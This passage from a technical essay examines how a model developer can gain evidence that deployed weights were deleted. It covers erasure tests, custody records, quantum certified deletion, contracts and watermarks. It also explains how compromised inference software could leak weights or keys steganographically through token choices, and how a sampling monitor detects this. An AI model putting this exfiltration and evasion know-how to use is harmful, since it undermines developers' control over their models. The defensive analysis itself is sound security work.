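Coverage also has to be much higher than on a microcontroller. A test that covers 90% of this server leaves 3.3 TB unaccounted for, enough for three copies of the model. If the developer wants to limit the unaccounted space to 10 GB (1% of the model and 0.03% of the server's storage), it would take about 23,000 random questions to reduce a dishonest operator's chance of passing to one in a thousand. At one millisecond per question this takes 23 seconds, which is practical on a fast link. A checksum over all the random data avoids sampling, but it can't be timed as tightly.

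Seeds would save most of the 44 minutes of sending, but they work less well for a fast server. By the formulas in Bursuc and colleagues, filling the GPU memory with 2³⁵ labels takes about 87 trillion hashes, or 18 minutes at the hashing speed assumed earlier. Their lighter graph takes about 20 seconds, but it relies on chains of only 16 hashes. A modern processor might compute such a chain in about two microseconds, well within any time limit that works over a network, so a server would need a graph with much longer chains.

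Their proof is also looser against attackers who store something other than whole labels. With 256-bit labels on a server of this size, it leaves about a fifth of the storage uncovered. This matters even if no attack is known, because the developer wants a guarantee. Longer labels would narrow the gap.

The tested server could get help from a second server in the same room, and a time limit would do little to prevent this. The second server could return data from its memory over a fast network in perhaps 20 microseconds, while the tested server needs about 100 microseconds to read its own disks. Any limit that gives an honest server time to read its disks therefore also gives the second server time to respond. The developer would have to disconnect every cable from the tested server except power and the link to the developer's own machine, or test all the site's servers at the same time so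 that none has free space to help another.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can't change the device's hardware, and say that software checks can't work otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for malware on a sensor, but an operator owns its server and can add a disk the size of a stick of gum, which the verifier would never fill. Someone the developer trusts therefore has to open the server and compare its parts with an inventory.

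With both precautions, the test takes a site visit of a few hours. It gives the developer evidence that doesn't depend on Intel's, AMD's or NVIDIA's signing keys, because a stolen key doesn't help an operator fit both 33 TB of random data and a model on 33 TB of storage.

The method remains largely untested at this scale. Perito and Tsudik used a sensor, Gil-Pons and colleagues erased at most 8 KB, and Bursuc and colleagues simulated the erasure of 32 KB on a desktop computer in a quarter of a second. None of them tested a GPU, though someone else may have tried the method on an AI accelerator. An engineer would have to write software that can reach every byte of GPU memory, and the test would not cover any region that the GPU's firmware reserves.

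A successful test mainly supports the third of the four claims, that known copies are erased, and only for the plaintext weights and encrypted files on that server. It also shows that the server wasn't running the model during the test, since there was no room for it. The test provides no evidence about copies that left the server before it began, and an operator with a copy elsewhere could load the model again an hour later.

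## Evidence that no other copy survives

An erasure proof covers the storage of one server during the test. The strongest of the four claims, that no usable copy survives anywhere, also covers disks the developer doesn't know about, such as a spare in a cupboard. A better test wouldn't find such a disk, because copying ordinary data leaves no mark on the original.

### The copying argument

Suppose two banks both had the plaintext weights on 1 February. The first bank is honest. That night, an administrator at the second copied the weights to a spare disk and locked it in a cupboard. On 1 March the developer asks both banks to delete the model and demands any evidence it wants, including logs, signed reports, an erasure test and a technician's visit. The second bank does exactly what the first does, on the same kind of machines, but leaves the spare disk in the cupboard.

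Everything the developer receives from the dishonest bank could equally have come from the honest one, so any test the developer designs will pass both banks with the same probability. The same is true if the administrator copied only the data key, since the bank already has the encrypted files.

The argument assumes that the second bank imitates the first perfectly. In practice, people buy disks, leave entries in transfer logs and talk to colleagues, so an investigation can find a hidden copy, though failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

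The argument also applies only once the operator has the plaintext, or the ciphertext with its key. An operator that never had either has no usable copy to hide. The developer therefore has to support the strongest claim mainly with evidence of what happened before the withdrawal.

### Quantum certified deletion

The one known exception to the copying argument relies on the fact that nobody can, in general, copy a quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to a locked safe. A recipient who returns the safe unopened has clearly given up its contents, whereas a recipient of an ordinary encrypted file may have kept a copy to decrypt once they get the key. Broadbent and Islam's scheme makes the encrypted message behave more like the safe.

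1. The sender writes random bits into qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. For each qubit she picks one of two bases, which are incompatible ways of writing and reading it. Reading a qubit in the basis she used gives the right bit. Reading it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.
2. She hashes the bits she wrote in the first basis and uses the result, with another random string, to mask the message. She keeps the bits she wrote in the second basis for checking.
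3. To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the second basis and sends back the results, which are an ordinary string of bits.
4. The sender compares the results with her check bits and accepts the deletion if they match.

The recipient doesn't know which qubits are which until the key arrives, so he can't spare the ones that protect the message. If he reads them all in the first basis instead, each check bit is a coin toss, and he would get 100 check bits right with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. (The real scheme tolerates some errors because quantum devices are noisy, so his chance is somewhat higher.) To cover cleverer strategies, Broadbent and Islam use an uncertainty relation for *n* qubits:

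*H*min(*X* | *E*) + *H*max(*Z* | *Z*′) ≥ *n*

Here *X* is the result of reading the qubits in the first basis, *Z* the result in the second, *E* whatever a cheating recipient has kept, and *Z*′ the answers he sends. The first term measures how hard *X* is to guess, and the second measures how much uncertainty about *Z* remains given the answers. Accurate answers make the second term small, so the first must be large, and the recipient can't recover the message even if he later gets the key.

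Broadbent and Islam's quantum encryption scheme doesn't work for installed weights because the recipient must send the proof of deletion before getting the key. They note that someone with both the key and the quantum ciphertext could extract the message without disturbing the ciphertext, then still produce a convincing proof. An operator paying to run the model needs the key on the first day. Once the weights are in GPU memory, they are ordinary bits that can be copied, so proof that one copy was deleted doesn't show that no other survives.

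The developer could protect only the 32-byte data key with qubits and leave the weights under ordinary encryption, but it would still have to release the key before the model could run. The method suits a key that nobody is supposed to use, such as a backup in escrow. Even then, the holder would have to keep the qubits intact for years, far longer than today's quantum memories can.

The scheme needs a quantum channel and a secret key for checking the proof, but later researchers have removed some of these restrictions. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption and to settings where the two sides exchange only ordinary messages. According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), Khurana and Bartusek have also built a version for homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

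An operator could in principle use such a version to run a model without ever decrypting the weights, then prove that the weights were deleted. But as the PKUS comparison showed, computing on encrypted data is far too slow to be practical, even for a small model.

### Custody records

Without quantum storage, the developer has to show that the plaintext weights and the data key never left attested hardware. A custody record is a log of every place where the key broker released the data key and a machine decrypted the weights. If only ciphertext reaches the site's disks, plaintext can exist only where the key has been, so a complete list of the key's locations includes every place where a usable copy could have started.

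For each place, the developer needs evidence that nothing usable left and evidence that nothing usable remains. The bank's record might look like this.

| Place | What it had | Evidence that nothing left | Evidence that nothing remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's build server | Plaintext weights, data key | The developer's own access logs | Log of the data key's deletion |
| Developer's key service | Wrapping key; data key while unwrapping it | Service logs | Deletion log, or a signed statement from a security chip |
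| Bank server 1, 4 January to 1 March | Data key and plaintext weights in a TEE | Attestation report at each start; review of the image's code | Deletion report of 1 March; GPU reset |
| Bank server 2, 4 January to 9 February | Data key and plaintext weights in a TEE | The same | Lease expired on 10 February; no deletion report, because the server had failed |

The record is useful even when it is imperfect. From the last row, the developer knows that one server never reported deleting the weights, and it can ask what the bank did with the hardware.

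*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a Nokia Bell Labs service that could supply some of the entries. The service issues certificates about confidential datasets, models and software. Anyone can check a certificate later without seeing the asset, even after the machine that produced the certificate has shut down.

1. The owner of a model checks the attestation report of a controller, a small program in an Intel SGX enclave. The owner then uploads the model and the code that will examine it. The code is public.
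2. The controller passes both to a confidential virtual machine, which only the controller can administer.
3. The virtual machine hashes the model and the code, then runs the code without network access. The code can write only to an output folder, and the machine hashes the files it finds there.
4. The controller signs all the hashes, together with the machine's estimated location and energy use. The signing key exists only inside the enclave, and the enclave's attestation report contains a hash of the matching public key.

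A buyer checks the report, then the signature, then the hashes. Akkus and Rimac ran the service on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an NVIDIA H100 and produced twelve example certificates. Certifying the benchmark results of a 135-million-parameter language model took about 65 minutes and produced a 25 KB certificate.

A certificate can include the certificates of its inputs, which is the feature most relevant to custody. Suppose a machine converts the weights to the number format that the bank's GPUs need. Its certificate would contain the hashes of the original file, the converted file and the conversion code. If another machine converted the result again, the second certificate would include the first, and an auditor could trace every converted copy back to the developer's original.

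CACTEE certifies only the computations that someone submits to it, but a custody record has to include every machine that had the key. The developer can include them all by having the key broker write the custody entry before it releases the key, and refuse the release if the write fails. CACTEE also doesn't cover deletion, and it makes the timestamp optional, but a custody record needs one.

Its threat model leaves out physical attacks, side channels and collusion between the asset's owner and the service provider, so at the bank it has the same weakness as the TEEs it runs on.

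### Gaps in the record

The custody record needs protection, because someone who can delete an entry can hide a copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a Merkle tree for its own logs, and the method also suits custody records. The logging device hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which depends on every entry. If the developer gives that hash to an outside auditor every day, nobody can later change or remove an old entry without causing a mismatch. The auditor still can't tell whether someone failed to write an entry.

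A copy could exist outside the record if a trial used unencrypted weights, a debugging image received the real data key, or an on-site key service lost its latest log entries when the bank restored a backup. A forged attestation report would be the most damaging, because the record would then contain a normal entry for a machine that had no trusted execution environment (TEE).

A gap in the evidence can also appear years later. If researchers find in 2028 that a version of the approved inference software let outsiders read its memory, the weights might have leaked from any machine that ran it. The developer can use the record to see which sites ran that version and for how long, though this doesn't close the gap.

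An unnoticed leak becomes more likely as more machines hold the weights. If each of 50 machines had an independent 1% chance of leaking them unnoticed, a figure used only for illustration, the chance that none did would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. This is a reason to use few machines and release keys only a few times. A developer should also state its confidence for the whole installation, not only for a typical server.

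### Weights hidden in the model's answers

Even a machine with perfect custody of the weights has to send out the model's answers. An attacker who has taken over the inference software after startup could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for instance by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. Hiding a message in ordinary text is called steganography.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a check for this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which tokens an honest server would have chosen.

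1. A gateway between the inference server and the outside world logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged messages at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each finished text in a single pass. This usually handles 3 to 10 times as much text per second as generating it did.
4. It scores each token by how likely an honest server was to choose it with that seed, and flags the tokens with low scores.

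The scores are necessary because honest servers don't always produce the same tokens. GPUs add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token is chosen. In the experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can hide information only in token choices that could pass as this normal variation.

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, 500 real chat prompts, and answers of up to 500 tokens. About 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the worst possible score, so the method includes a second test of whether the model ranked the token among its most likely choices.

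On the largest model, the combined check cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5%, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in the introduction.

Checking a random sample of messages is enough to notice a sustained theft. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

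The bound holds under these assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The gateway logs every message, and nobody alters the log.
- The attacker can't predict which messages the server will check, and can't choose the random seeds.
- The attacker has no side channel and no physical access to the hardware.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the check for a company that runs its own servers. In a hospital, the operator runs the network, and the developer can't read the log because it contains patients' data. The check would have to run in a second TEE at the hospital. That machine needs the plaintext weights too, so it also has to be listed in the custody record.

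At a small site, the check also matters less for the weights than for the key. Suppose the hospital's model writes 20 million tokens a day. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so the answers could carry at most about 42 MB a day. Even without the check, smuggling out a terabyte would take more than 60 years.

The data key is only 256 bits long. In the researchers' simplified model of their check, 2% of tokens leave a choice between two options, so the answers could leak about 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, 12,800 tokens are enough to leak the key, and the hospital produces that many in under a minute. This is a theoretical limit, not a demonstrated attack, but no plausible filter on the answers would protect a key that small. The developer's code should therefore wipe the data key as soon as it has loaded the weights, before it accepts the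 first request.

### Which model is running

When a developer replaces an old model with a new one, it can ask the operator to prove that the new one is in use. This proof does not show that the old model was deleted, although an operator could easily offer it as evidence of deletion.

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in which a company gives its model to many devices, such as phones, and each device adapts its copy to the user's private data. Later, the company has to remove the influence of certain training examples. It tells each device which weights to set to zero, and the device adjusts its other weights to compensate.

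The device then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of mathematics that shows it made the agreed change but does not reveal its weights. The proof refers to commitments, values that fix the old and new weights without disclosing them. Producing the proof for an image classifier took about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory.

Maheri and colleagues state that they do not address erasure of the earlier model, and that an archival copy may persist on the device. Their guarantee, "verifiable use", requires every later prediction or update to refer to the new model's commitment. A company can enforce this if it sees the predictions. But a bank that runs the old model for its own staff doesn't need anyone outside the bank to accept the predictions, so it can produce valid proofs for the new model on one server and use the old model on another.

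Proving every answer with zero-knowledge proofs would be too slow. Rinberg and colleagues report that these proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for LLaMA-2-class language models.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) makes a similar distinction for training data. It describes a system that can rebuild a language model as if certain records had never been in the training set, and that leaves those records out of the store it uses for rebuilding. The paper notes that this shows only that the records are absent from that store, not that they have been erased from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies. It also notes that the final weights can't prove that nobody ever processed the data.

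### Contracts, certificates and audits

Many contracts have a return-or-destroy clause, which requires the recipient to return or destroy confidential material when the contract ends, and often to confirm this in writing. For weights, the duty to destroy is the one that matters, because a recipient can return a file and still keep a copy.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) impose such a duty for software that customers install on their own systems. When the agreement ends, the customer must permanently delete all copies of the "Licensed Materials", a term defined broadly to cover code, containers, data and other works. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the terms, dates the section to 2 June 2026.

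The section doesn't mention model weights, although the definition seems wide enough to include them. It also doesn't require a certificate of deletion or give OpenAI a right to inspect the customer's systems. OpenAI could add both in a separate agreement with a customer that received weights. As written, the section would make keeping a copy a breach of contract, but OpenAI would have no evidence of whether the customer had complied.

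Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, show that a certificate of deletion may add little evidence that the data is gone. In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had given the firm user data he had collected through a quiz app. Facebook demanded that both delete the data and obtained certifications that they had. In March 2018 it announced that it had received reports that some of the data had not been deleted. Cambridge Analytica insisted that it had deleted everything.

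For more than two years Facebook had relied mainly on signed statements that its user data had been deleted, and the doubts came from people who talked to journalists. A firm that had deleted the data would have signed the same statements, and if accused in 2018 it would also have struggled to clear itself, because nobody can prove that no copy exists.

A deletion certificate makes a later lawsuit easier. If a named officer has signed for a specific list of machines and backups, as on NIST's form, finding a copy on one of them shows that a particular statement was false. The developer can write the list from the custody record so that the operator can't leave out a server it wants to hide.

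Auditors can look beyond the certificate by comparing the bank's purchase records with the registered processors, checking the network logs for large transfers, and interviewing the administrators separately. Sending the whole model over the network would take hours and should show up in traffic records if the bank kept them, so the contract has to require those records from the start. An audit is most useful against a single dishonest employee, because the rest of the bank has no reason to help conceal the copy. It is much weaker if the bank's management made the copy and prepared for the visit.

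Penalties can also deter an operator that the developer can't inspect. Suppose a bank would save $2 million by keeping the model and expects a 5% chance that the developer finds out. If the bank cares only about money, it will delete the model when the penalty is more than $2 million / 0.05 = $40 million. Many customers would refuse a contract with a penalty that large. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the penalty would only need to exceed $4 million, so raising that chance is one reason to mark each copy.

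### Marked copies

A watermark or fingerprint is a hidden mark in a model that helps its owner recognise it later. In January 2024, someone published a language model online that resembled those of the French AI company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

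Mensch didn't say what part the watermark had played in tracing the leak. Such a watermark can show that a leaked model is the developer's and, if each customer's copy has its own mark, which customer's copy leaked. The watermark couldn't undo the leak, because anyone could already download the files.

A simple mark shows how a developer can tell copies apart. For each site, the developer picks a secret pattern *b* of +1s and −1s, and adds a tiny amount δ·*b*ᵢ to each of *n* chosen weights *w*ᵢ. When a model *w*′ leaks, the developer computes a score for every site:

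score = (1 / *n*δ) · Σ (*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ) · *b*ᵢ

The score is close to 1 for the site whose copy leaked and close to 0 for the others. With a million marked weights, chance alone moves the other scores by only about 0.001. Compressing the weights adds rounding errors, but these mostly cancel out over so many weights. Marking takes the developer little extra work if it already encrypts a separate copy for each site.

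*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, with current fingerprinting methods for image generators, several customers can easily merge their models into one whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs. The simplest attack is to average their weights.

Suppose each fingerprint is a string of 64 random bits. Two customers' strings differ in about 32 places, and if the merged model gives random bits there, it matches each customer in about 48 of 64 places, or 75%. A developer that accuses only customers with a 90% match would accuse neither. The paper proposes a defence, ACT, that aims to make the merged model work too badly to be useful. The paper studies image generators, so the result may not carry over to language models.

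If a thief offers the stolen model only as an online service, the developer can't examine its weights. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a fingerprint for this case. The developer trains the language model to memorise certain texts, and later checks whether a suspect model assigns those texts unusually high probability. In the paper's tests, the fingerprint was still detectable after pruning, which removes some of the weights, and after merging with other models.

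The check needs the probability of each token, which a service that returns only text doesn't reveal. The paper notes that nobody has systematically studied attacks designed to erase the memorised texts. A match shows that the service runs the developer's model, but not which site the copy came from, unless each site's copy memorised different texts.

A mark that points to the bank doesn't prove that the bank leaked the model. An intruder may have stolen the bank's copy, or an employee of the developer may have taken the same marked file before the developer sent it. The developer can reduce doubt about its own employees by marking and encrypting each copy inside a TEE and keeping no marked plaintext afterwards.

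The developer can read a mark only in a model that it can obtain or at least query. If the second bank runs its hidden copy only for its own staff, the developer cannot test that copy.
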